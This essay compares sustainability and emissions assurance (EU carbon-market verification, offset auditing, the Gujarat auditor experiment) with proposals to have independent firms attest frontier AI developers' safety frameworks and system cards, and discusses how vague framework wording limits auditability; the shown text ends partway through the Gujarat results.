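# Mandatory sustainability assurance as a precedent for attesting AI safety disclosures

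## What an assurance report is, and what frontier AI developers disclose

In sustainability assurance, an independent firm checks a company's environmental and social reporting and gives a written conclusion on it. Companies bought assurance voluntarily for years before governments made it compulsory in some settings. The EU first required it for the emissions that factories and power stations report under its carbon market, and much later for the broader sustainability reports of large companies. Australia and California have set their own timetables for assurance of climate disclosures. Sustainability reports combine measured quantities, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, with judgments about which risks matter to the business, plans for what the company will do by 2040, and estimates of what a warmer world might cost it.

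Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish documents with a similar mix of content. They report test results, judge how dangerous a model is, and promise what they will do if a later model is more dangerous. Some lawmakers and researchers want independent firms to check these documents too. Sustainability reporting is a natural place to look for a precedent because it is one of the few fields where the law has already required assurers to check this sort of material in bulk.

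### Three parties and a statement

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the standards that audit firms in most countries follow. Its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the general standard for checking anything other than past financial statements. It defines an assurance engagement as work in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to express a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in information the practitioner did not produce. ISSA 5000, the newer international standard for sustainability assurance, keeps the same model. The IAASB's *International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000 Implementation Guide* (2025) lists five elements that every assurance engagement must have.

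Take an invented cement maker that reports emissions of 1.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for the year.

- **Three parties.** The company answers for the figure, the assurer checks it, and the users (investors, regulators, perhaps neighbours of the plant) rely on it. Usually the company also hires the assurer.
- **A subject matter.** Here it is the gas that left the chimneys. The assurer's conclusion concerns the company's statement about the gas.
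- **Suitable criteria.** These are the rules for turning the gas into a number: which sources count, which emission factors apply, what the company must disclose alongside the total.
- **Evidence.** Fuel invoices, meter calibration records and laboratory analyses would all serve.
- **A written report** with a conclusion at a stated level of assurance.

If any one of these is missing, the work is a different service. When a consultant tells the cement maker whether its data systems are ready for a future check, the advice has no user outside the company, so it is not assurance under the guide, however useful the company finds it. "Agreed-upon procedures" are not assurance either, because the practitioner runs a list of tests the client has approved and reports the results without drawing a conclusion.

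The cement example is an *attestation*, in which the company measures and the assurer gives a conclusion on that measurement. In a *direct engagement*, the assurer also does the measuring. ISSA 5000 covers only attestation. The two are easy to confuse with AI, because outside bodies already test models and publish their own results. Such testing is closer to a direct engagement, or to plain research, and it does not establish whether the developer's own document is correct.

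An assurance report's value depends mostly on the criteria used. The IAASB requires criteria to be relevant to users' decisions; complete, so that applying them does not leave out something users would want to know; reliable, so that different assurers in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results; neutral; and understandable. Under the standard, vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. Assurers may presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body with an open process, unless there are indications to the contrary. A company may also write its own criteria, provided they would not mislead users.

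*ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements*, as published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants (2025), defines a misstatement as a difference between what the company disclosed and what it would have disclosed had it applied the criteria properly. Omissions count, and so does information that obscures the disclosures. A misstatement is *material* if it could reasonably be expected to influence users' decisions. If the assurer finds a material misstatement and the company will not fix it, the assurer must modify the conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, the assurer accepts the statement "except for" the problem; in an adverse one, the assurer rejects the statement as a whole. An assurer who cannot get enough evidence may have to disclaim any conclusion. An assurer can also add an *emphasis of matter*, which points readers to something in the company's report,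 such as a doubt about the company's survival, without modifying the conclusion.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Assurers give either reasonable assurance, which is the level of an ordinary financial audit, or limited assurance, which is a lighter check. The wording below comes from two model reports in the IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), written for the same hypothetical company, one at each level. The procedures come mainly from ISAE 3000.

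| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean conclusion | "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the report fails to give a fair presentation | "In our opinion", the report gives a fair presentation |
| Where the assurer looks for risk | Each disclosure as a whole | Each claim within a disclosure, for example that a total is complete |
| The company's controls | The assurer learns how the company prepared the figures and often tests no controls | The assurer examines the design of the controls, confirms that they exist and, when relying on them, tests whether they work |
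| Typical procedures | Questions to staff; comparisons of trends and ratios, often on quarterly totals; smaller samples | Larger samples; comparisons precise enough to expose a material error, often on monthly data; more checking against outside sources |
| An odd figure turns up | The assurer may ask for an explanation and weigh it against what is already known | The assurer looks for further evidence and, if it conflicts with the first view of the risks, revises the plan |

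The difference in wording reflects a difference in work. How far a reader can rely on "nothing has come to our attention" depends on how much checking the practitioner did, which the reader cannot tell from the phrase alone. The IAASB acknowledges that limited assurance spans a wide range, from raising users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just short of reasonable assurance. Two clean limited conclusions with nearly identical wording can therefore rest on quite different amounts of checking, so a limited report has to summarise the work done.

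Even in a limited engagement, if the assurer comes to believe that the information may be materially misstated, the standard requires more work until the assurer can confirm or dismiss the concern. The guide gives an example of the attitude assurers should take. A maker of tinned and dry food reports lower emissions and explains that a lockdown cut its production. A member of the assurance team thinks people probably bought more tinned food during lockdown and suggests checking the sales records. The records show a rise in sales, so the team goes back to management. The check required some knowledge of the business and a willingness to question the first answer, but no laboratory work or large sample.

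Limited assurance still requires a well-defined subject. Under ISAE 3000, subject matter or criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. An assurer who has failed to find enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer does less checking of a statement that could in principle be checked fully. People who propose "starting with limited assurance" for a new field sometimes seem to want a softer opinion on claims too vague for a firm one, which the standards do not offer.

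### How much a clean conclusion is worth

Assurance risk (the standards call it engagement risk) is the risk that the assurer gives a clean conclusion on a materially wrong report. ISAE 3000 names three components, and auditors traditionally multiply them:

**assurance risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the assurer's procedures also miss it. The assurer can change only detection risk, so it must check more at a company with messy data and weak controls to reach the same overall risk. If the product of inherent risk and control risk doubles, detection risk has to halve.

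The standard contains no such formula and sets no percentages. Under the standard, weighing these risks is a matter of professional judgment, and the level of assurance ordinarily cannot be quantified. The numbers that follow are therefore illustrative.

Suppose 100 companies prepare reports. Material errors arise in 40, and the companies' controls catch half of those, so 20 reports are still materially wrong when the assurers start work. Suppose also that assurers never raise a false alarm.

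If their procedures catch half of the wrong reports, 10 slip through. The assurers issue 90 clean conclusions, 80 on sound reports and 10 on wrong ones, so 10 in 90, or about 11%, of the clean conclusions sit on a materially wrong report. If the procedures catch 95%, one wrong report slips through among 81 clean conclusions, which is 1.2%. With *p* for the share of reports that are wrong beforehand and *d* for the share of those that the assurer catches, the general expression is

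**share of clean conclusions that are wrong = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)**

The multiplication formula gives 10% and 1% for the same cases. It gives the failure rate among all 100 reports, but someone reading a report with a clean conclusion wants to know the rate among clean reports. The two rates are equal if, before publishing, every company corrects the errors that the assurer finds, because all 100 reports then receive clean conclusions.

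The example shows how much the answer depends on the quality of reporting before assurance begins, although no standard equates limited assurance with catching half of the errors, or reasonable assurance with catching 95%. If half of all reports in a new field are materially wrong, a check that catches half of those leaves a third of the clean conclusions wrong, and even a check that catches 95% leaves nearly 5% wrong. A light check can therefore give readers less to rely on in the early years of a mandate, when legislators tend to prescribe it, than the same check would once reporting is mature and well controlled.

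### What frontier AI developers publish

Frontier AI developers publish three main kinds of safety disclosure. A *safety framework* is a developer's policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when its models reach stated levels of capability. A *system card* accompanies a particular model and describes the tests the developer ran, the results, the safeguards, and usually where the developer thinks the model stands against its framework. A *risk report* gives the developer's broader case about how much danger its models pose with the safeguards in place, and may cover several models.

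METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most centre on capability thresholds. For example, the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rated a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it could give novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021. OpenAI committed not to deploy such a model until safeguards had sufficiently minimised the risk. Nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds, nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

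For an assurer, a developer's framework would be both a disclosure in its own right and the obvious source of criteria for checking the developer's other disclosures. The assurer could check whether the company ran the tests its framework requires, when it requires them, and responded to the results as promised. The developer would therefore have written the criteria for its own examination. The assurance standards allow this, but they presume criteria to be suitable only when they come from law or a recognised expert body.

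The frameworks' vague wording is a problem here. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing the largest decisions, including whether to pause development. The team concluded that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

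Those percentages do not directly measure auditability. The team chose the criteria and acknowledges that the scoring involves judgement, and a framework could lose many points for omitting good practices while stating its few commitments precisely. The finding about vague language matters more here than the totals, because vague language conflicts with the requirement that different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results. Two competent assurers could easily disagree about whether a model's help to a novice is "meaningful". Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds because methods for assessing these risks are still young and developers need flexibility. That may well be right for running a safety programme, but it does not give an assurer a standard to apply.

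### Four kinds of statement

We can sort companies' disclosures by what an assurer could check them against. The examples here are invented, except for the last AI entry, which paraphrases a commitment in Meta's framework.

| Kind of statement | Sustainability example | AI example | What an assurer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past fact | The plant emitted 1.2 million tonnes | The model solved 62 of 100 test problems | Records, and sometimes a repeat of the measurement |
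| Process followed | The board reviewed climate risk twice | An internal group approved the threat models before release | Minutes, logs, interviews |
| Judgement | Water scarcity is not a material risk to the business | The model does not reach the "High" threshold | Whether the company applied its criteria and had evidence for the result |
| Forecast or commitment | Emissions will halve by 2035 | Development will stop if a model reaches critical risk and the company cannot mitigate it | Whether the method and assumptions are sound and disclosed, and whether a plan exists |

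A single sentence in a disclosure often combines facts, judgements and forecasts. "The model does not reach the threshold" rests on test scores, which are past facts. It also rests on a judgement that the testers drew out everything the model could do, an issue that only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison address. If the claim is meant to hold for the life of the product, it includes a forecast that users will not find much better ways of exploiting the model after release. An assurer could therefore confirm every score in a system card without confirming the claim readers care about, that the model does not reach the threshold.

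General assurance standards allow attestation of more than past facts. ISAE 3000 gives the example of a company's statement that its internal control operated effectively against named criteria, which is a claim about a process. It also allows for information about the future, but warns that the evidence is likely to be less objective. The assurer cannot compare a forecast with the outcome when signing the report, so detecting a misstatement in a forecast has to mean finding a bad method, an unsupported assumption or a missing disclosure.

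The IAASB's two model reports, one for limited assurance and one for reasonable assurance, each give a clean conclusion on a whole sustainability report, including a climate transition plan that rests on hypothetical assumptions. Both include the same warning to readers about the plan. On paper, then, an assurer can give reasonable assurance, the higher level, on a document that contains forecasts. But the model reports involve no real company and no assurer who might be sued or lose a client, so they don't show which of the four kinds of statement sustainability assurance has managed to attest in practice, or at what level.

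## Emissions verification in the EU carbon market

The EU's carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (ETS), requires reasonable assurance every year on a non-financial figure, each company's emissions. Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, or the equivalent in certain other gases. The EU caps the supply of allowances, auctioning some and giving others to industry free, and companies can trade them. A company that understates its emissions therefore pays too little.

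In the EU carbon market, an *installation* is a fixed site, such as a power station or a cement works. The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025) lists 8,704 installations for 2024, with verified emissions of about 1.03 billion tonnes. An independent assurer, called a *verifier*, checks each installation's annual emissions report. The Commission set the rules for this work in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), which it has since amended. The regulation gives installations no limited-assurance option.

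### The annual cycle

The process starts with a monitoring plan, in which the operator (the company that runs the installation) sets out the boundaries of the site, the fuels and materials that count, the meters, the calculation factors and the method for filling gaps in the data. The national authority must approve the plan and any significant changes to it. The European Commission (2025) explains in its annual report on the carbon market that this approval stops operators from choosing their methods arbitrarily or varying them over time.

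Most operators calculate their emissions. A plant that burns 160,000 tonnes of coal, each releasing 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide, reports 400,000 tonnes. In 2024, only 274 installations (3.2%) used instruments to measure the gas itself continuously. The rules grade methods by accuracy. Sites that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year must use the most accurate grade for their main fuels and materials unless they show that doing so is technically infeasible or unreasonably expensive. Among the very largest sites, 97 (about one in six) fell short of the top grade on at least one parameter.

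The operator hires the verifier, which must first judge whether it has the right people and enough time to do the work. Under the European Commission's verification regulation, the contract must let the verifier charge for extra time if the data are messier than expected, which gives it one less reason to stop checking early. The verifier plans its work around the inherent and control risks. It traces the data from the original meter readings to the reported total, recalculates figures and compares them with outside sources.

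The verifier also visits the site to inspect the measuring devices, interview staff and look for emission sources missing from the emissions report. It may skip the visit at some simple or remote sites, such as a small or medium-sized plant that burns only natural gas bought through a legally controlled meter. The authority usually has to approve skipping the visit, and the verifier must still visit in its first year with a client and at least every third year after that. Before the verifier issues its report, a qualified reviewer who took no part in the work checks the whole file.

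The verifier gives one of four opinions: the emissions report is satisfactory; it contains uncorrected material misstatements; the verifier could not get enough evidence; or departures from the permit or the monitoring plan leave too much unclear. Unlike a financial auditor, the verifier cannot give an "except for" opinion, so an emissions report either passes or fails.

The operator sends both reports to the authority by 31 March and surrenders its allowances by 30 September. It pays a penalty of €100, which rises with inflation, for each tonne it fails to cover on time, and it still owes the allowance.

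The regulation does not count permitted measurement uncertainty as a misstatement. If the approved plan allows a fuel meter an uncertainty of, say, 2.5%, a deviation within that range is not an error. The verifier therefore checks whether the operator arrived at the figure the plan should produce, which may differ slightly from actual emissions. A verifier who finds that the operator is breaking the EU's monitoring rules must report it even if the authority has approved the plan.

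### Who may verify

A national accreditation body must accredit each verifier for the industrial activities it checks. Accreditation in one country counts in all the others. This matters for small countries; six countries had only foreign verifiers in 2024. An auditor needs experience in both auditing data and monitoring emissions in the relevant sector, so an accountant without that technical background could not lead the verification of a steelworks. The verifier must have a competent evaluator observe its auditors on site.

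Operators choose and pay their verifiers, but the European Commission's independence rules bar verifiers from owning an operator, belonging to one or trading allowances. A firm cannot verify an emissions report if it wrote the report, drafted the monitoring plan or helped build the reporting system. After five consecutive years at one installation, the lead auditor must stay away from it for three years. The firm can continue with a new lead auditor if it takes steps each year to reduce the risk to its impartiality.

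### A plant that reports 400,000 tonnes

The regulation sets the materiality threshold as a percentage of the year's reported emissions. The size classes and counts below come from the European Commission's tables for 2024.

| Category | Annual emissions | Installations | Materiality level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under 50,000 tonnes | 6,186 (71.1%) | 5% |
| B | 50,000 to 500,000 tonnes | 1,951 (22.4%) | 5% |
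| C | Over 500,000 tonnes | 567 (6.5%) | 2% |

The coal plant above is in category B, so its materiality level is 20,000 tonnes. The test becomes stricter when a plant's emissions pass 500,000 tonnes and it moves into category C, because the level drops from nearly 25,000 tonnes to about 10,000.

The Commission assumes an average price of €75 per allowance when it values its climate funds. At that price, the plant's 400,000 tonnes are worth €30 million and the 20,000-tonne threshold is worth €1.5 million. The Commission's revenue and volume figures for the 2024 auctions imply a lower average of about €65, which would make the total €26 million. Prices also vary considerably. *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026), a notice from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, reports that they fell 29% over three months in early 2026.

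Suppose the verifier finds that a faulty scale under-recorded the coal and that the plant emitted 424,000 tonnes. The verifier tells the operator, which must correct the report. Once it does, the verifier can approve the report, and the operator needs 424,000 allowances. If the operator refuses, the verifier cannot call the report satisfactory, because the 24,000-tonne error exceeds the threshold. The authority then makes its own estimate of the emissions using cautious assumptions, so the operator cannot expect to gain by refusing.

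An operator that corrects the report but surrenders only 400,000 allowances by the deadline faces a penalty of at least €2.4 million. It must still surrender the missing 24,000 allowances, worth €1.8 million at the Commission's price.

If the error is only 12,000 tonnes, worth €900,000, it is below the threshold, but the operator must still correct it. If the operator does not, the verifier must ask what caused the error and describe it in the verification report, which the authority sees. The verifier may then pass the emissions report, or may decide that the nature of the error makes it material despite its size. The 5% threshold therefore limits what the verifier can let through with a clean opinion.

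### How well verification works

According to the European Commission's carbon market report, operators responsible for over 99% of emissions from power, industry and aviation met their obligations on time in the 2024 cycle. Installations surrendered allowances for all but about 3.4 million of their 1.03 billion verified tonnes. These figures measure whether companies surrendered allowances for the emissions they reported, not whether the reports were accurate. If undetected errors lowered every installation's reported emissions by 2%, the reports would omit about 20 million tonnes, six times the shortfall in surrendered allowances, and the compliance rate would be the same.

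The Commission also rates verifiers' own compliance as high. None of the 94 verifiers accredited for installations lost its accreditation in 2024, though national bodies suspended one, in Romania, and narrowed the permitted activities of two others. This is only weak evidence of quality, because countries seem to supervise verifiers and record breaches very differently. Croatia accredits three verifiers but accounted for 23 of the 50 breaches of the verification rules that countries reported for 2024, while Germany accredits 17 and reported none, a gap that is unlikely to reflect differences in verification quality alone.

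Authorities' reviews of verified reports are a more direct test. In 2024 authorities rejected 37 such reports, 14 for non-compliance and 23 for other reasons that the European Commission's tables do not specify. That is about 0.4% of installations, but France made 30 of the 37 rejections. Fourteen administrations say they analysed every report in detail, and twelve of those rejected none. Sweden analysed only 5% in detail, and Belgium and Bulgaria 10%.

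The twelve are the best evidence in the verifiers' favour, but an authority that finds a mistake may just ask the operator to fix it, and then no rejection appears in the statistics. Measuring the real error rate would require re-verifying a random sample of reports from scratch, and none of these counts is based on that.

Authorities made their own conservative estimates of emissions for 62 installations, either to replace a reported figure or to fill in a missing one. They do this when a report arrives late, the verifier gives a negative opinion or the report breaks the monitoring rules, so we can't tell how many of the 62 cases involved a verifier rejecting a bad figure. Authorities in nine countries penalised 31 installations for surrendering too few allowances.

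The scheme's earlier record was worse. In 2015 the European Court of Auditors examined the 2008 to 2012 trading period and found that countries had not properly implemented or harmonised the monitoring and reporting of emissions. According to the trade news service Carbon Pulse, the audit also found that national authorities had not adequately checked the verifiers and had made too few on-the-spot checks at installations. Supervision was inconsistent even though the system had been running for years, emissions were a measurable physical quantity, and each tonne had a market price. In 2024, inspectors in 18 countries visited installations, while about a dozen countries reported no such visits.

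### Which conditions are necessary

Five features seem to make reasonable assurance possible here. The subject is a physical quantity, the law prescribes the methods, an authority approves the monitoring plan in advance, money depends on the result, and public bodies supervise both the companies and the verifiers. The system has enough unusual cases to test whether most of these features matter.

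Reasonable assurance doesn't depend on operators having to pay for their emissions. Since January 2024, larger plants that burn municipal waste have had to monitor and report their emissions under the ETS without surrendering allowances. The European Commission's verification regulation also applies to their reports, so verifiers must still give reasonable assurance. Shipping companies had to supply verification reports from 2018 but didn't surrender their first allowances until 2025. The money at stake probably explains why governments and companies accept such thorough checks every year, but it also gives operators a reason to under-report, which makes the verifier's job harder.

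Advance approval comes closer to being essential, at least legally, because a verifier may decline to give an opinion if the authority has not approved the plan. But if data are missing and the operator cannot get its method for filling the gap approved in time, the verifier can still proceed by checking that the method does not underestimate emissions or cause a material misstatement. Financial auditors also give reasonable assurance on accounts even though no authority approved the accounting policies in advance.

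The main benefit of approval is that it settles disputes over method before anyone knows which method gives the lower bill, and it spares the verifier from having to argue them with a paying client.

Some operators can also replace the standard methods. In 2024, 31 installations, which together emitted about 2 million tonnes, used what the rules call a fall-back approach because the standard methods did not suit them. These operators can choose their own method, but they must quantify the uncertainty of their annual total and show that it stays under a limit fixed by law. The verifier checks that calculation.

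It is less clear how much verification depends on the subject being physical. A coal supplier keeps its own record of what it sold, which the operator does not control, and a verifier can compare that record with the operator's figures. Financial auditors have no such record for estimates of how many customers will fail to pay, yet they give reasonable assurance on accounts that include them. ETS verifiers also check estimates in a small part of their work. Some operators must carry out the recommendations of an energy audit to keep their full free allowances, unless the investment would take more than three years to pay for itself. This pay-back time depends on expected savings. If the audit does not state it, the verifier checks the inputs and whether the operator applied the method correctly, but does not have to predict whether the savings will occur.

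A verifier could do all this work without a public supervisor, but if the operator ignored a negative opinion, nobody could impose an emissions figure or a penalty. The 2008 to 2012 experience also suggests that verification becomes uneven when authorities neglect it. Public supervision therefore looks necessary for a mandate that outsiders can rely on.

All of these exceptions still need a definite rule for what counts as an error. The ETS can express that rule as 5% or 2% because everything in an emissions report can be added up in tonnes, unlike the contents of a company-wide sustainability report. The rule does not have to be perfect from the start. For the EU's new carbon levy on imports, the European Commission's *Regulation 2025/2546* (2025) provides for materiality thresholds for each type of good and allows the thresholds to be revised as verifiers gain experience.

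## Carbon offset validation and an experiment on paying environmental auditors

Carbon offset developers run projects that are meant to prevent emissions, such as protecting a forest, building a wind farm or handing out efficient cookstoves. A registry issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a project is supposed to have kept out of the air, and companies and governments buy the credits to count against their own emissions. Before the registry issues any credits, an outside firm, called an auditor or a validation and verification body, has to check the project.

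A verifier in the EU carbon market checks what a plant emitted. An offset auditor also has to judge what would have happened without the project, which cannot be measured directly.

### Baselines and additionality

The *baseline* is the estimate of emissions without the project. Credits are the baseline minus the emissions that occurred.

In a hypothetical forest, clearing one hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The project's developer predicts that without protection, loggers and farmers would clear 1,000 hectares a year. In the project's first year, they clear 200.

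**credits = (1,000 − 200) × 400 = 320,000**

Suppose that they would have cleared only 400 hectares without the project. The project then prevented (400 − 200) × 400 = 80,000 tonnes, and three-quarters of the credits represent no avoided emissions. The baseline was 2.5 times the correct figure, but the credits are four times what they should be, because subtracting the 200 hectares magnifies the error. Satellite images can confirm the 200 hectares that were cleared, but not the 1,000 in the baseline, because that clearing never happened.

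A project is *additional* if it would not have gone ahead without the money from credits. Developers often argue this on financial grounds. For example, a wind farm's investors might want $10 million a year, when the developer forecasts $9 million from power sales and $1.5 million from credits. On these figures, the wind farm needs the credits. But if it generates 12% more power than forecast, sales alone bring in just over $10 million, and the investors would have built it anyway. A modest error in one input can therefore make every credit invalid. The developer also knows much better than the auditor what return the investors would have accepted.

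Under ISO 14064-3, the international standard for checking greenhouse gas statements, *validation* evaluates whether the assumptions, limitations and methods behind a statement about future results are reasonable, while *verification* evaluates whether a statement about past data is materially correct. In the forest example, a validator considers the forecast of 1,000 hectares before the project earns anything, and a verifier later checks the 200 hectares and the arithmetic. The verifier generally accepts the validated baseline until the programme's rules require a new one. A "verified" credit therefore depends on both a checked measurement and an older forecast that the same or another auditor found reasonable.

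### Suspensions under the Clean Development Mechanism

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), created under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries sell credits to richer countries that had emissions targets. Project developers chose and paid their auditors, but a UN executive board accredited the auditors, decided which projects to register and could overrule an auditor's favourable opinion.

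The board suspended DNV, the market's dominant auditor, in late 2008. DNV had validated nearly half of all registered projects, according to Energy Risk's *UN suspends carbon credit verifier DNV*, and a spot check had found five breaches of procedure. *Accreditation of Major CDM Auditor, DNV Suspended*, from the campaign group International Rivers, lists the official reasons as staff without the right technical expertise, a lack of internal audits and undocumented decisions. The board had reinstated DNV by February 2009, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV's CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). In September 2009 the board suspended SGS UK, which it also later reinstated. In March 2010 it suspended TÜV SÜD and, in part, the Korea Energy Management Corporation.

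The TÜV SÜD case is the most informative because it concerned additionality. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* says that the firm had given some projects a positive validation opinion despite concerns about their additionality. The board concluded that this cast doubt on the firm's ability to resist undue pressure. It also objected that TÜV SÜD treated three months' work in a technical area as enough experience.

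The board could reach that finding without knowing whether the projects were additional, because it only had to compare the auditor's opinions with the auditor's own doubts. This test is useful but can't catch an auditor who has talked itself out of its doubts or never had any. The other suspensions mainly concerned staffing and procedure, which a supervisor can inspect without judging any baseline.

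When the board did review the auditors' judgements on additionality, it often disagreed. Carbon Market Watch's *TÜV SÜD in the spotlight despite suspension (Newsletter #9)* (2010) reports that this was the usual reason projects failed to win automatic registration. The newsletter also published a rating of the auditors, with grades ranging from D to F. Suspension may not have deterred the auditors much. An analyst quoted in Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors* said the UN had such a backlog of credits to issue that other projects would take the place of TÜV SÜD's.

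### How many credits were real

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of the emission reductions claimed by carbon credit projects actually occurred, in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*. They searched almost 65,000 papers and kept only those that used randomised trials or careful comparisons, for instance between a protected forest and similar land outside the project. That left 14 studies of 2,346 credited projects, which account for almost a billion tonnes of credits, about a fifth of all those issued. The team used another 51 studies, of similar activities that had not earned credits, to help explain the results.

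The team calculated what it calls the offset achievement ratio:

**offset achievement ratio = emissions reductions achieved ÷ credits issued**

Across the credited projects the ratio was below 16%.

| Type of project | Share of credits that represent real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production | 68% |
| Avoided deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying waste sulphur hexafluoride | 16% |
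| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No statistically significant reduction |
| Improved forest management | No statistically significant reduction |

These figures may not apply to the whole market because the search found no qualifying studies of landfill gas, industrial efficiency or carbon capture projects. Some of the included research could also be wrong. Verra, the largest voluntary registry, rejects an earlier study led by team member Thales West that put the real share of forest credits at about 10%. But the poor results for wind farms and cookstoves don't depend on a model of deforestation, and the true average would have to be far higher than estimated for most of the credits to be real.

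Most of the causes that Probst and colleagues give concern the programme's rules. Developers could choose favourable data or make unrealistic assumptions, some approved methods were inappropriate, and credits attracted projects that would have gone ahead anyway. An auditor could therefore honestly and correctly pass a project under those rules and still help create credits that represent no reduction in emissions.

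### Bad audits and bad rules

Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, put more of the blame on the auditing system. They looked up who had audited 95 Verra projects already known to have overstated their benefits. Transparency International U.S. reports in *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025) that 64% of Verra's active auditors had validated at least one of these projects. REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor* reprints Coglianese and Giles's own figures, 21 of 33 auditors and 305 audits.

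The 64% is the share of all approved auditors who had worked on at least one of the flawed projects, although Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) describes it as the share of auditors on these projects who failed to spot the flaws. It is a poor measure of how often an auditor fails. Verra had 2,485 registered projects, or about 75 for each of the 33 auditors. If the 95 flawed ones (about 4%) had been scattered at random, an auditor with 75 projects would have had roughly a 95% chance of handling at least one. The study also states that its sample is not representative, since the projects were chosen because they were flawed. Its results support the narrower claim that the problem extends beyond a few rogue firms.

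Verra replied in *Beyond the Headlines* that four auditors were responsible for most of the validations in which it had identified problems. This is consistent with the 64% figure, which counts auditors with at least one bad project rather than the bad projects themselves. The reply also divides the 95 projects into three groups, which involve quite different failures.

- **Rice growing.** Verra suspended four auditors involved in 37 projects over their performance. Here the registry itself accepts that auditors were at fault.
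- **Forest protection.** Verra says that its earlier crediting methods needed updating and that the research on these projects does not blame the auditors. It has since written a new method. Experts disagree about that one too: on the panel that approved it for an industry quality label, 4 of the 26 members dissented, according to another statement by Verra.
- **Cookstoves.** The developer, C-Quest Capital, disclosed in 2024 that its former chief executive had allegedly committed misconduct, including fraud, that led to excess credits. Verra argues that an audit is not to blame for a client's crime.

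Coglianese and Giles answer that it doesn't matter why the credits were undeserved, because auditors signed off in every case. That is a fair reply to anyone who advertises auditors as a guarantee, but it is less helpful for deciding what to fix. If a method allows an inflated baseline, a braver auditor who applies it will get the same number. A better method won't help if auditors approve false data about rice fields. The cookstove case is harder to classify, since a determined fraud can deceive a competent auditor, but an auditor can visit households and see whether the stoves are there.

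According to REDD-Monitor, the auditors' trade association says that auditors assess whether projects conform to the methods and the registry's rules, and that the programme operator is responsible for issuing credits. Verra, the registry, similarly says that an auditor's job is to check whether a project has credibly followed the rules. Assurance ordinarily works this way, but people in the market have told buyers that auditors make sure a project's climate benefits are real, which is a much stronger claim.

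Auditors can't only check conformity, though, because the rules also require judgement. "No quantitative measurement can demonstrate that a project is additional or permanent," Coglianese and Giles write in a passage quoted in Accounting Today's *Auditors fail in role of safeguarding carbon offsets*. An auditor has to decide whether the developer's story is believable. Carbon Market Watch's *Carbon market auditing process inherently flawed, concludes new paper* (2025) explains that this makes the conflict of interest worse because people tend to unknowingly read ambiguous evidence in the way that suits them, and an auditor's income depends on the developer. Registries have a similar interest, because their fees rise with the number of credits.

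Verra defends the practice by saying that audited parties pay their auditors in almost every industry. It relies on accreditation, its own staff's review of each audit, and, since 2024, a scorecard for each auditor. A critic quoted by Accounting Today says buyers now have carbon credit ratings, which grade a project's risk on a scale and so depend less on an auditor's yes-or-no judgment.

The offset evidence doesn't show how much the payment arrangement matters. Nearly all of these auditors worked for the developers they were checking, so there is no group of auditors paid in another way to compare them with.

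### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) created such a comparison for factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sends a report to the state regulator.

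The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. The researchers inferred that auditors often weren't taking all the readings.

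The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. They assigned each plant in the reformed group an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of research money, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, with the least accurate quarter of auditors receiving 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half receiving 52,500.

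Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the plants' auditors. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pollutant at the same plant in both groups. The compliance rates in the table are derived from the study's regression estimates.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the legal limit | About 85% | About 67% |
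| Engineers' readings within the legal limit | About 56% | About 62% |
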